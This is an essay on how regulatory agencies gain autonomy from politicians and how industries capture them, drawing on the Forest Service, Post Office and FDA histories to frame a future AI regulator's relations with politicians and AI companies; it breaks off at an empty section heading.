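# How an AI regulator could withstand politicians and still be captured by AI companies

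## What autonomy and capture mean

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes and enforces rules for some activity, such as selling medicines, running a bank or flying passengers. Elected politicians write the law it works under, vote on its budget and, in most systems, choose its leaders. The firms it regulates supply much of its information and often hire its former staff. Either group may want decisions that the agency's own experts would not make. Researchers study how agencies come to act on their own judgement against the wishes of politicians (*bureaucratic autonomy*) and how industries come to steer their regulators (*regulatory capture*).

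Autonomy and capture now both matter for artificial intelligence. The United States, Britain and the European Union have set up offices to test or supervise frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American politicians are arguing over whether to create a fuller regulator. Such a regulator would have to deal with presidents and legislators who hold strong views about AI, and with a few rich companies that know more about their own systems than any government office does.

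An agency that wants to resist politicians needs supporters outside government. Politicians control its budget and legal powers, and they will use that control unless doing so would hurt them. The political scientist Francis Rourke wrote in 1969 that the ability to attract outside support was the first source of an agency's power. But the outsiders with the most money, the best lobbyists and a permanent stake in a regulator's decisions are usually the firms it regulates. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon write in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* that freedom from politicians often comes "at the price of capture by other interests".

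### How an agency earns autonomy

Autonomy is an agency's ability to act on its own judgement when politicians or organised interests would prefer otherwise. The idea owes most to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. His *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) asks why some American government departments won this freedom between 1862 and 1928 and others did not. Autonomy differs from discretion, which is the leeway that a statute grants. A legislature can let an agency set safe levels for a pollutant as it sees fit, and can take that leeway back with another statute, but it is unwilling to do so when the agency has autonomy.

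Carpenter gives three conditions for autonomy. The agency's officials must have distinct preferences, meaning aims that do not simply repeat those of a party, a legislature or an interest group. The agency must have a unique capacity to do its work, because politicians will not put up with a stubborn agency if they can easily get the work done elsewhere. And it must have a reputation rooted in several independent networks, so that its support does not come from only one party, class or trade.

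Carpenter's third condition is that an agency has support from many different groups. An agency with a single client group depends on that group, which Carpenter treats as a form of capture. An agency is in a better position if its supporters include doctors, women's clubs, merchants and newspaper editors, who agree on little else, because it can risk annoying any one of them. Each is an allied constituency, meaning a group outside the agency that will defend it in ways that hurt politicians who attack it. Politicians then defer either because the public would notice the loss of something only the agency can provide, or because the agency's allies would do them too much damage if they attacked it.

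Reputation, in this theory, means what an agency's audiences believe about its distinctive competence, honesty and purpose. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, stress that these beliefs sit in a network of many audiences, and they separate four sides of reputation:

- Performance: does the agency get its job done?
- Morality: is it honest, and does it protect the people in its care?
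- Technical skill: does it have the expertise its task demands?
- Procedure: does it follow fair and accepted rules?

An agency's reputation can be strong in one respect and weak in another. If a drug regulator uses excellent chemistry to pull a dangerous medicine but skips the hearing it owes the manufacturer, its technical reputation improves while its procedural reputation suffers. Audiences also care about different aspects of an agency's reputation. Judges look hard at procedure and scientists at skill. Regulated firms tend to prize speed and predictability, so an agency that protects its reputation mainly among firms will learn to value these too.

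In Carpenter's account, an agency's legal form matters less to its autonomy than one might expect. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads, was meant to be independent of party politics but took orders from the dominant coalitions in Congress. Ordinary departments under the president had more autonomy. Hiring civil servants on merit did not secure autonomy either, partly because presidents still appointed top officials and organised interests could influence whom they chose.

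Caughey and colleagues accept much of this history but dispute the definition. They argue that a wide network of supporters may help produce autonomy but should not be part of its meaning. They also object to the requirement that an agency's preferences differ from those of politicians, because an agency would then lose its autonomy the moment it persuaded Congress to agree with it. They ask only that the agency form its goals through a process that could have led to different ones. This seems right, though it makes autonomy harder to observe. An agency that agrees with its minister may be independent or merely obedient, and we can tell which only when the two conflict.

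The opposite of autonomy from politicians is political interference, in which elected officials or their appointees override an agency's judgement on a matter the law gives to the agency. A legislature that narrows the agency's job by passing a new statute is not interfering in this sense, because it changes which matters the law gives to the agency. Caughey and colleagues distinguish three ways outsiders constrain an agency. Outsiders can prevent an action, for instance by refusing to fund it. They can reverse it afterwards. Or they can let it stand and punish the agency with budget cuts or lost jobs. Punishment is the hardest to study, because officials who expect it will avoid the action, leaving no punishment to observe.

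An agency's freedom from politicians can weaken democratic accountability. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that a strong reputation makes an agency harder to oversee, until elected representatives stop trying. Voters cannot remove the agency's officials, and the audiences that protect those officials are not accountable to anyone. Bertelli and Busuioc add that outsiders have trouble telling real expertise from well-advertised claims of it. They concede that reputation can produce better policy, but argue that scholars have counted this benefit and ignored the harm to democracy.

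### How an industry captures its regulator

Capture happens when an industry, by its own efforts, shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The most influential account of why this should be common is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated the article with it ever since.

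Stigler begins with the state's power to compel people, which an industry can profit from in four ways: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hurt rival products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. An industry may prefer one of the others to a cash subsidy. Stigler's example is the system of quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year when, on his figures, the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to the business, a drawback that quotas did not have.

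Voters put up with this because five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans was about $25 each, too little to be worth an evening of reading about import policy. The refiners gained enough from the same policy to justify a lobbying campaign. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. A representative who votes against favours for ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who save a few dollars each time barely notice.

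Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Some rules clearly protected the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls that trucks could not threaten, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result supports Stigler's view that organised interests shape rules. It gives weaker support to the view that one industry controls them, because limits also reflected the opposing interests of farmers and the condition of the roads, which Stigler included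 to represent the general public's interest.

Stigler thought criticising the ICC for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, the only way to get a different commission was to change the political support behind it. Carpenter also thinks an agency follows its supporters. Stigler expected those supporters to be the industry, but Carpenter found agencies that had recruited others.

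Firms can capture a regulator with threats as well as with bribes, campaign money and the promise of a later job. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole have modelled capture as collusion between regulator and firm, while Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella have modelled how firms threaten a well-meaning regulator with political or legal retaliation.

Companies can capture a regulator through information even if its officials are neither greedy nor afraid, because regulators must often learn about an activity from the people who carry it out. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how American agencies can be overwhelmed by complex material from interest groups, because they must consider every submission. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, has shown that when a subject is complicated enough, policy will tend to favour the industry even if regulators sincerely pursue the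 public interest, because they cannot act without what the industry knows. McCarty adds that the public may still be better off than under a ban or with no rules at all. If this is right, policy that favours industry in a technical field is weak evidence that anyone has corrupted the regulator.

Regulators can also be captured more subtly, through shared culture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argues that this helps explain why American bank regulators became so sure before 2007 that lightly regulated finance served the public. Regulators, he argues, judge arguments partly by who makes them, as everyone does. They lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know socially (relationships). Experiments support the general psychological claim. Trainee officers in the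 Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. In another experiment, players offered more money to "stars", who had supposedly earned the title in a trivia quiz but had received it more or less at random.

In finance, all three pressures pushed in the same direction. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so an official meeting a bank's representative might well have been dealing with a former colleague, or with someone doing the kind of work the official would later do. Kwak describes a site visit in 2010 by staff of the new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's main regulator, thinking the employee was one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

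The experiments show that such biases exist, and the anecdote shows that some regulators identified with banks, but neither shows that identification changed a particular rule. Kwak admits this, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he also concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation and that there is hardly any data on, for example, which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

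### What a charge of capture has to prove

Because capture is so easy to suspect, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for asserting it. The accuser has to do three things:

1. State a view of the public interest, one specific enough that argument or evidence could show it to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
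3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement raises the question of whose view of the public interest to use. Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests the purposes written into statute as one workable standard. This helps when an agency strays from its law, but much less when the law itself favours the industry because the industry influenced the legislature, as the railroads apparently did in Texas.

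The third requirement matters most because every regulation moves money around. A search for winners will always find some, and they will always have had a motive. Carpenter and Moss revisit an 1892 letter, often cited by capture theorists, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the ICC. Olney wrote that the commission would grow ever more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter is proof that an interested lawyer predicted capture, but not that his prediction came true.

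In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations trying to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had pressed for it. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. The Civil Aeronautics Board let no new trunk airline start up between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closest of any American agency to meeting their standard for capture, but they find proof that the airlines caused the policy elusive.

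They accept that a standard this high will miss some real capture. It misses the most where Kwak's mechanisms are at work. If regulators come to think like bankers from spending their days among bankers, and no bank intended this, the third requirement is not met, although the public may lose just as much. One can fairly call such a case industry influence, and look for remedies, without calling it capture.

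Capture can lead to less regulation as well as more. Stigler had in mind firms that use rules to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think these cases account for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades.

Capture is weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this using the regulation's benefits (*B*), its ordinary costs (*K*) and the loss that capture causes (*C*). Capture is weak while *B* − *K* − *C* stays above some minimum that makes a policy worth having, and strong once it falls below. If that minimum is zero, a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is worth keeping as long as capture takes away less than 60. A rule with benefits of 45 and the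 same costs becomes harmful once capture takes away more than 5. Whether a captured regulator is worth having therefore depends on how much good its rules would do without capture, as well as on how much influence industry has.

The remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation when they found capture. That recommendation follows only when capture is strong, and even then replacing the agency may be wiser than abolishing it, especially if the firms' aim was to weaken the rules. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and weak capture is nearly everywhere. Their judgement rests on case studies of a modest number of mostly American agencies, so it is better read as an informed guess than as a measured rate.

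### Free from politicians, free from firms

Caughey and colleagues would not call an agency highly autonomous if it were free from Congress but captured by an interest group. That is sensible as an overall verdict, but it doesn't distinguish dependence on politicians from dependence on industry, and the two may need opposite remedies. Insulating an agency from elected officials does not reduce the influence an industry already has over it, and may remove the only outside force able to end that influence. The grid below therefore treats the two kinds of dependence separately.

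| | Free from firms | Not free from firms |
|---|---|---|
| Free from politicians | The Forest Service after 1905 charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees while their allies in Congress protested. | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, backed Citibank in court against the wishes of 25 states. |
| Not free from politicians | The Interior Department, in handing out Civil War pensions, did the bidding of congressional Republicans. | The ICC took its orders from Congress and, according to generations of economists, favoured the railroads. |

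These placements are rough. The pension office had no industry to regulate, though a veterans' association, the Grand Army of the Republic, pressured it much as an industry might. The bank regulator's placement is the most debatable. During a lawsuit over credit card late fees, the regulator proposed a rule that supported Citibank's side, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. But the rule defied state governments, which is easier for a federal agency than defying Congress. Kwak also grants that there was a respectable argument for the rule, since freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper.

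Dependence on politicians and dependence on firms can also be hard to tell apart, because firms often influence an agency through politicians. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a textbook case of capture. Christopher Carrigan studied the agency and found that much of the pressure in the industry's favour had come from voters and elected legislators, who had given it conflicting aims. From outside, such an agency looks the same as one that an oil company has captured, and a law protecting its director from dismissal would leave those conflicting aims in place.

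Each historical case, from the Post Office to the nuclear regulators, therefore has to be placed by both row and column. The movement to watch for is from left to right along the top row. This happens when an agency wins its freedom from politicians with the help of allies, and the regulated firms then become the allies it most needs. Carpenter's theory implies that a broad enough coalition prevents this, and the Forest Service offers some early support. The Service charged ranchers for grazing even though their associations had joined the campaign to give it the forests.

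## The US Post Office and Department of Agriculture, 1862 to 1928

In 1905 Joseph Cannon, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, lost a fight with Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture. Congress had moved the nation's forest reserves, about 85 million acres of federal woodland, from the Interior Department to Pinchot's department, where he meant to run them more strictly than Cannon and his allies would have allowed. Cannon had once denounced Pinchot's bureau on the House floor as a "cheat and a fraud". Carpenter opens *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* with Cannon's anger because a theory of autonomy has to explain how the head of a minor bureau could beat the Speaker of the House.

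### How Pinchot won the forests

In 1898, Pinchot took over Agriculture's small forestry division, which employed the government's foresters. Interior's General Land Office ran the forest reserves, largely with political appointees who had no training in forestry. Pinchot argued that such people could not manage forests scientifically, and that the office took too long to issue permits for logging, mining and grazing. According to the Forest Service's centennial histories, the complaint about delays won him support from businesses.

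Pinchot lobbied congressmen, lumber companies and journalists. By late 1901 he had won over President Theodore Roosevelt and the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Allen Hitchcock, who recommended giving away part of his own department. The historian Paul Gates, in *Administration of the Public Forest Lands*, calls this an unheard-of thing for a bureaucrat to do. But in June 1902 the House voted the transfer down by 100 to 73, after Cannon argued that it would make the reserves more expensive to run.

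Pinchot then persuaded Roosevelt to appoint two commissions on related subjects and served on both. One of them recommended the transfer. A scandal at the Land Office also helped him. Its commissioner, Binger Hermann, became entangled in frauds over public timberland in Oregon and was later indicted for destroying evidence. Pinchot meanwhile gathered supporters who had little else in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society, the National Board of Trade and associations of western ranchers.

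Some of these supporters wanted something in return. Ranchers wanted grass for their herds, and the Interior Department had banned grazing on the reserves from 1898 to 1901, so Pinchot supported controlled grazing. He also opposed turning parts of the reserves into game preserves, although wildlife groups wanted them, including a hunting club to which he and Roosevelt both belonged. He assured large timber owners in the Pacific Northwest that careful management of the reserves would put less lumber on the market and so raise the value of their trees. This last offer was a limit on rival supply, which Stigler thought was one of the favours industries seek from government.

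Both houses passed the transfer without a counted vote, and it became law in February 1905. Congress also let the new Forest Service spend its receipts from timber and grazing for five years, which weakened the legislature's control over its budget. A few months later Pinchot began charging ranchers for grazing, though the act had not anticipated such fees. Ranchers used to free range rebelled, and one senator marvelled that Pinchot had acquired the "right to legislate as to how lands shall be preserved". Pinchot's promises to industry show that he was willing to make concessions for its support, but the ranchers, at least, had not gained control of the Service.

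Congress retaliated in 1907 by barring the president from creating further reserves in six western states without its consent. In the House in March 1908, Representative Mondell of Wyoming accused Pinchot of illegally paying for forest officials to attend conventions in the West, according to the newspaper article *Mondell Rushes to Attack* (1908). Pinchot's opponents also complained of his "publicity machine", which mailed more than nine million circulars a year. But the Service kept its forests and its fees, and by 1908 it had 1,500 staff and 150 million acres.

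Pinchot's friendship with Roosevelt could explain much of this. The two men rode together, and Pinchot served as an informal bodyguard when the president slipped away from the Secret Service. President William Taft, who had no such friendship with Pinchot, dismissed him for insubordination in January 1910. The Service's later record is better evidence for Carpenter than Pinchot's own victories, because by then the Service had lost its patron. By 1921 it employed 2,572 people, about twice as many as the Land Office. Two later Secretaries of the Interior, Albert Fall and Harold Ickes, tried to get the forests back and failed. But Gates notes that Ickes came close, and that Fall's attempt collapsed with the Teapot Dome scandal, which ruined Fall.

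Pinchot's colleague Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Chemistry Bureau, built a larger coalition. He campaigned for about twenty years for a national law against adulterated food and medicine, while Congress repeatedly voted his bill down. More than a hundred organisations eventually backed it, including the American Medical Association, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the Grange (a farmers' association) and state food officials. Wiley and his staff helped write the act that Congress passed in 1906, from which the Food and Drug Administration later grew.

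### Mail to the farm

In the late nineteenth century most American farmers had to fetch their own mail, a trip that often took a full day. They collected it from a "fourth-class" postmaster, usually a shopkeeper who ran the post office from his general store and owed the job to the party in power. Members of Congress valued these postmasters, who numbered about 77,000, as local organisers. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, the Post Office had more patronage jobs than all other government departments combined.

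John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became Postmaster General in 1889, proposed delivering letters to farms (rural free delivery), along with a parcel service and a government telegraph. Congress was wary because the Post Office was losing more than ten cents on every dollar it took in. Wanamaker ran small experiments in 1891, invited people to petition Congress, and then asked for $6 million, but Congress set aside only $10,000. Wanamaker's successor, Wilson Bissell, refused to spend it and said he would need at least $20 million. NALC's *Rural delivery*, a history from the letter carriers' union, says that figure turned out to be guesswork. Congress raised its offer to $40,000, and the first permanent experiment began in October 1896 with five routes in West Virginia.

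August Machen, the superintendent of free delivery, made the programme grow. He belonged to a group of reformers, many of them from the Railway Mail Service, who disliked the slack habits of local postmasters and wanted to run the whole system from Washington. From 1898 Machen asked communities to petition for routes. A petition needed the signatures of about 150 families, and an inspector then visited, mapped the proposed route and recommended for or against it. Each petition put a congressman under pressure from his voters to fund more routes.

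In 1901 Machen obtained a rule that each community receiving a rural delivery route must lose at least one fourth-class post office. Congress had long protected these offices, and the postmasters fought the change. But by 1912 the country had 58,729 post offices, about 18,000 fewer than when the rule began. Congress made rural delivery permanent in 1902, and in effect accepted losing a large part of its own patronage.

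The department was also getting better at its work, and Carpenter holds that a reputation has to rest on real capacity. The postal deficit fell from 13 per cent of revenue in 1897 to about 2 per cent in 1910. Carpenter's *From Patronage to Policy* (1999) examined 36 Iowa post offices and found that costs fell as the share of railway-trained inspectors overseeing them rose. This is a correlation in one state, but *Strengthening State Capacity* reports a similar pattern using records from over 2,700 cities. Where civil service reform reached a city's post office, letters went astray less often, unit costs fell and fewer workers lost their jobs when the party in power changed.

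Inspectors could also refuse politicians. In 1900 the Iowa towns of Calmar and Ossian petitioned for routes with the support of their congressman, Gilbert Haugen. The inspector found that the routes overlapped with one from a neighbouring town, and Machen's office closed both cases. A Georgia senator complained that an agent there "thinks he is the Post Office Department". Yet the inspector who dealt with Haugen most often had a relationship with him that Carpenter calls mutual dependence. The inspector campaigned for Haugen, and chose "active" and "strong" Republicans as carriers when Haugen suggested nobody.

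### What the Interior Department lacked

The Interior Department gained less autonomy than the Post Office or the Department of Agriculture, although it seemed better placed to gain it. It controlled the public lands, and an 1879 law empowered it to pay billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans. Its money went to people of every class, both sexes and every state. Agriculture was among the smallest departments, and the Post Office had few scientists or professionals. Size and formal power therefore cannot explain which departments gained autonomy.

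Interior had many beneficiaries but few allies. On pensions it answered to congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, and when officials proposed centralising the system, nobody outside the department supported them. Interior could not risk displeasing these patrons, whereas Pinchot could charge ranchers for grazing because women's clubs and merchants did not object to the fees. Wiley's supporters defeated repeated attempts to restrict his bureau, and a congressman who wanted to weaken it would have faced doctors, farmers and temperance campaigners together.

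The same advantage helped the Post Office against the banking industry. When it proposed opening savings banks in post offices, bankers' associations tried to limit the scheme. Farmers' groups, journalists and welfare reformers supported the department, which also cited the bank panic of 1907 to argue for the plan. European immigrants who distrusted private banks were natural customers. Congress passed the plan in 1910, and the department was soon running savings banks in nearly every post office that sold money orders. If bankers had been the department's main constituency, the proposal would probably have died early.

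Interior also lacked a reputation for doing anything well. It briefly hired Filibert Roth, a trained forester, to improve its management of the reserves, but Roth could not work with Hermann and left for the University of Michigan. In 1902 Congress gave the department more than $100 million to irrigate the West, with wide freedom in how to spend it, more than Pinchot had. Because the Reclamation Service wasted the money, Congress had put all its projects under outside review within about a decade.

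### Was Congress in charge all along?

Samuel Kernell, a political scientist who studied rural delivery with Michael McDonald, argues instead that members of Congress used the department to win votes. Farm organisations were calling for rural delivery before Wanamaker took it up. Wanamaker's campaign failed, and he later complained that "the real boss of the department is Congress". From 1893 to 1896 Congress kept offering money, which the Postmaster General kept refusing.

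Kernell also points out that a Republican who had narrowly taken a seat from the Democrats, and was running again, could expect about 17 early routes for his district, while a Democrat who had taken a seat from the Republicans could expect one or two. The petitions suited members too, because each mailbox reminded voters of their congressman's help, while the department took the blame for refusals. Even the closing of post offices fits this account, since members may have wanted to get rid of postmasters who stood in the way of new routes and preferred that someone else fire them. Once Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency after 1896, they could leave the details to officials who shared their aims. Kernell calls this delegation, though to an observer it would look much like autonomy.

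Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, replied that Kernell had the sequence wrong. He argued that the petitions began with Wanamaker's appeal in 1891, rose and fell through the decade, and multiplied after Machen's call in 1898, rather than flowing steadily from the countryside. He wrote that Bissell refused the $10,000 Congress offered because the scheme needed millions. Carpenter also denied that evidence of politics counts against his argument, because he sees successful officials as politicians of a sort, who build alliances and trade favours to get programmes that elected politicians had not designed.

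Carpenter accepts that the partisan pattern was real but argues that officials had their own reason for it. They needed routes that earned money, and literate, prosperous areas, which tended to vote Republican, sent more mail. This explains a general tilt towards Republican districts better than it explains the special generosity to members in close races.

Kernell is more convincing on the early years, when the head of the department was the obstacle, and on who received routes. Carpenter is more convincing on 1898 and after, though neither has found a document that settles whose idea it was to close the post offices. The grazing fees are a better test between them than rural delivery, where the department and the Republican majority mostly wanted the same thing. Western members of Congress openly opposed the fees for years, and the Forest Service charged them anyway.

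### Reputation against democratic control

If Carpenter is right, some unelected officials could defy elected ones without being punished. Bertelli and Busuioc argue that oversight weakens because legislators tend to investigate an agency when constituents complain, and an agency's admirers rarely do. The agencies with the most power can therefore receive the least scrutiny. An agency can also build a new coalition behind its own aims, until politicians abandon the purposes of the legislators who passed the original law.

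Their example is Britain's Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks until the government abolished it after the financial crisis. Before 2008, ministers, foreign regulators and the bankers it supervised all admired its "light touch". It had failed to notice how fragile the bank Northern Rock was. Its reputation made others slow to question its supervision while it was being lenient with the industry.

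Carpenter's requirement of many different allies would not fully answer them, because, as they put it, "A diverse audience does not a representative audience make." The Post Office under the anti-pornography campaigner Anthony Comstock illustrates the danger. With the help of prohibitionists, wealthy members of vice-suppression societies and doctors opposed to abortion, Comstock turned the mail service into a feared moral police force. His allies were varied, but they did not include the people whose mail he stopped. The same independence also helped postal officials refuse when Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to turn these policing powers on their political opponents after 1905.

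One answer is that elections at the time were not very representative either. Most American women could not vote in federal elections in 1905, and women's clubs gave some of them a way to influence forest and food policy. Kling's *Steve Teles Defends Technocrats* quotes another answer from the political scientist Steven Teles. Voters pay attention to a subject briefly, and Congress passes a law. Then the public loses interest while the affected industries keep lobbying. Making an agency more responsive to politicians at that stage may make it more responsive to those industries, so an independent agency may serve the original law better. This is a good argument for an agency that is carrying out its statute, but a weaker one for Pinchot's fees, which the statute had not mentioned.

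By contrast, Samuel DeCanio argues in *The Autonomy of the Democratic State* (2007) that voters know almost nothing about most of what governments do, so officials often need no public approval. If he is right, an agency that must earn a reputation is easier to hold to account than one that works unnoticed, because it has to explain itself to somebody.

Elected politicians also kept the power to overrule even the strongest of these agencies. Congress stopped the growth of the western forest reserves in 1907, and Taft dismissed Pinchot, the most celebrated bureau chief in Washington. Pinchot's reputation had made such actions politically risky, but politicians took the risk when they cared enough.

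## How the FDA gained power over drug companies

The 1906 law that Harvey Wiley's coalition won gave his bureau, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), little control over medicines. Officials could act against a bad drug only once it was on sale. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1938 and again in 1962, after which no company could legally sell a new prescription drug in the United States without the agency's explicit approval. This legal power to keep a product off the market is called gatekeeping power.

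The drug industry and the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' association, fought many of these increases in the FDA's power. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, that capture therefore does not explain most of the agency's history.

### Chasing drugs already on sale

The 1906 Act let officials seize adulterated or misbranded drugs that had crossed state lines. Manufacturers also had to state on the label if a drug contained any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history on the agency's website, this rule alone led many manufacturers to drop such ingredients. But nobody in government checked a drug before it went on sale. The AMA had sought federal evaluation of new drugs without success, so it set up its own council, which tested drugs for a fee and accepted advertisements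 in the AMA's journal only for those it approved.

Even the ban on false labels was narrow. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a product sold as a cancer cure, that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not about what it could cure. Congress responded by banning false claims of a cure only where the seller intended to defraud, which was very hard to prove. In the mid-1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail that some patients were taking instead of insulin. The maker produced grateful letters from customers as proof of his good faith. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market.

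The FDA used such cases to campaign for a stronger law. It put Banbar in an exhibition with a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, all of them legal. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, a reporter named the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors". Journalists and consumer groups took up the cause, but the bill remained in Congress for five years.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and that no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA sent out nearly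 all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who helped recover all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. Selling the medicine as a "solution" would have been legal. The FDA could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

In June 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to send the FDA a new drug application, with evidence that the drug was safe, before selling it. The agency could refuse an application if the safety tests were inadequate. It could also inspect factories and act against false claims of a cure without having to prove fraud. But the company did not have to show that the drug worked, and it could start selling if the FDA had not objected within sixty days (or 180, if the agency extended the period). Officials stretched their new power by treating worthless drugs for cancer and diabetes as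 "unsafe", since patients who relied on them might go without real treatment.

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day limit

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she was one of seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed all new drug applications. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from the Merrell company for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey said her supervisors chose it for a newcomer because a sleeping pill ought to be easy to review.

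Reviewers could stop the sixty-day period by telling the company that its application was incomplete and listing the gaps. The FDA's chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. Its pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival was little evidence that it was safe. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. She thought Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not yet think it was dangerous.

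Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in long-term users of thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter too but had not told her about it. She reasoned that if the drug could damage an adult's nerves in a few months, it might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine, and she asked for evidence on pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. Murray kept calling, and said the company wanted to be on the market by Christmas, its best season for sedatives. WETA quotes Kelsey as saying that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs". In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell gave up its application.

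The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market, but some 20,000 Americans still took it. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, and told some of them that it would soon go on sale and that they did not need to worry much about records. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had the drug until April 1962. Kelsey remembered the agency tracing about seventeen affected children in the United States, and said that about half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. The 1938 Act allowed the FDA to regulate experimental drugs, but Junod notes that it had not used this authority over clinical trials before 1961.

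Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry, at first about its prices. Companies defended them by citing the cost of research, which led senators to ask how good the research was. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that a typical company handed samples to local doctors and collected letters reporting that the patients "all got along fine". Kefauver's bill was failing until the *Washington Post* reported in July 1962 how Kelsey had held back thalidomide. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October.

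Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, challenges the idea that these disasters produced the laws by themselves. A review by a former FDA employee in the magazine Asterisk summarises the book's evidence. The sulfanilamide deaths got limited press coverage until a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. The story about Kelsey reached the *Post* through a leak from Kefauver's subcommittee. In both cases the FDA had already helped to prepare a bill and had just shown that it was competent.

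The content of the 1962 law supports Carpenter. Thalidomide was dangerous, but it worked as a sedative. Yet the law's main new requirement was proof that drugs work, which Kefauver's hearings had shown to be missing. The disaster seems to explain the law's timing better than its content.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments changed the agency's position in several ways:

- **Approval:** The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and silence no longer counted as consent.
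- **Effectiveness:** Companies had to provide "substantial evidence", from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a drug did what they claimed.
- **Trials:** Companies had to send the FDA animal data and a plan before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent.
- **Drugs on sale:** Companies had to report harmful side effects, and the FDA could order drugs off the market.

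Congress had not defined a well-controlled study, so the FDA could set its own standard when it reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 solely on evidence of safety. Thirty expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences rated the drugs. Manufacturers sued to stop the agency from withdrawing drugs, and at first they won. In 1970 the FDA issued rules that denied a company a hearing unless it produced favourable results from at least two acceptable studies, and the courts upheld the rules. By the end of 1971 the agency had considered dozens of requests for hearings and found none with enough evidence.

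### How approval disciplines a company

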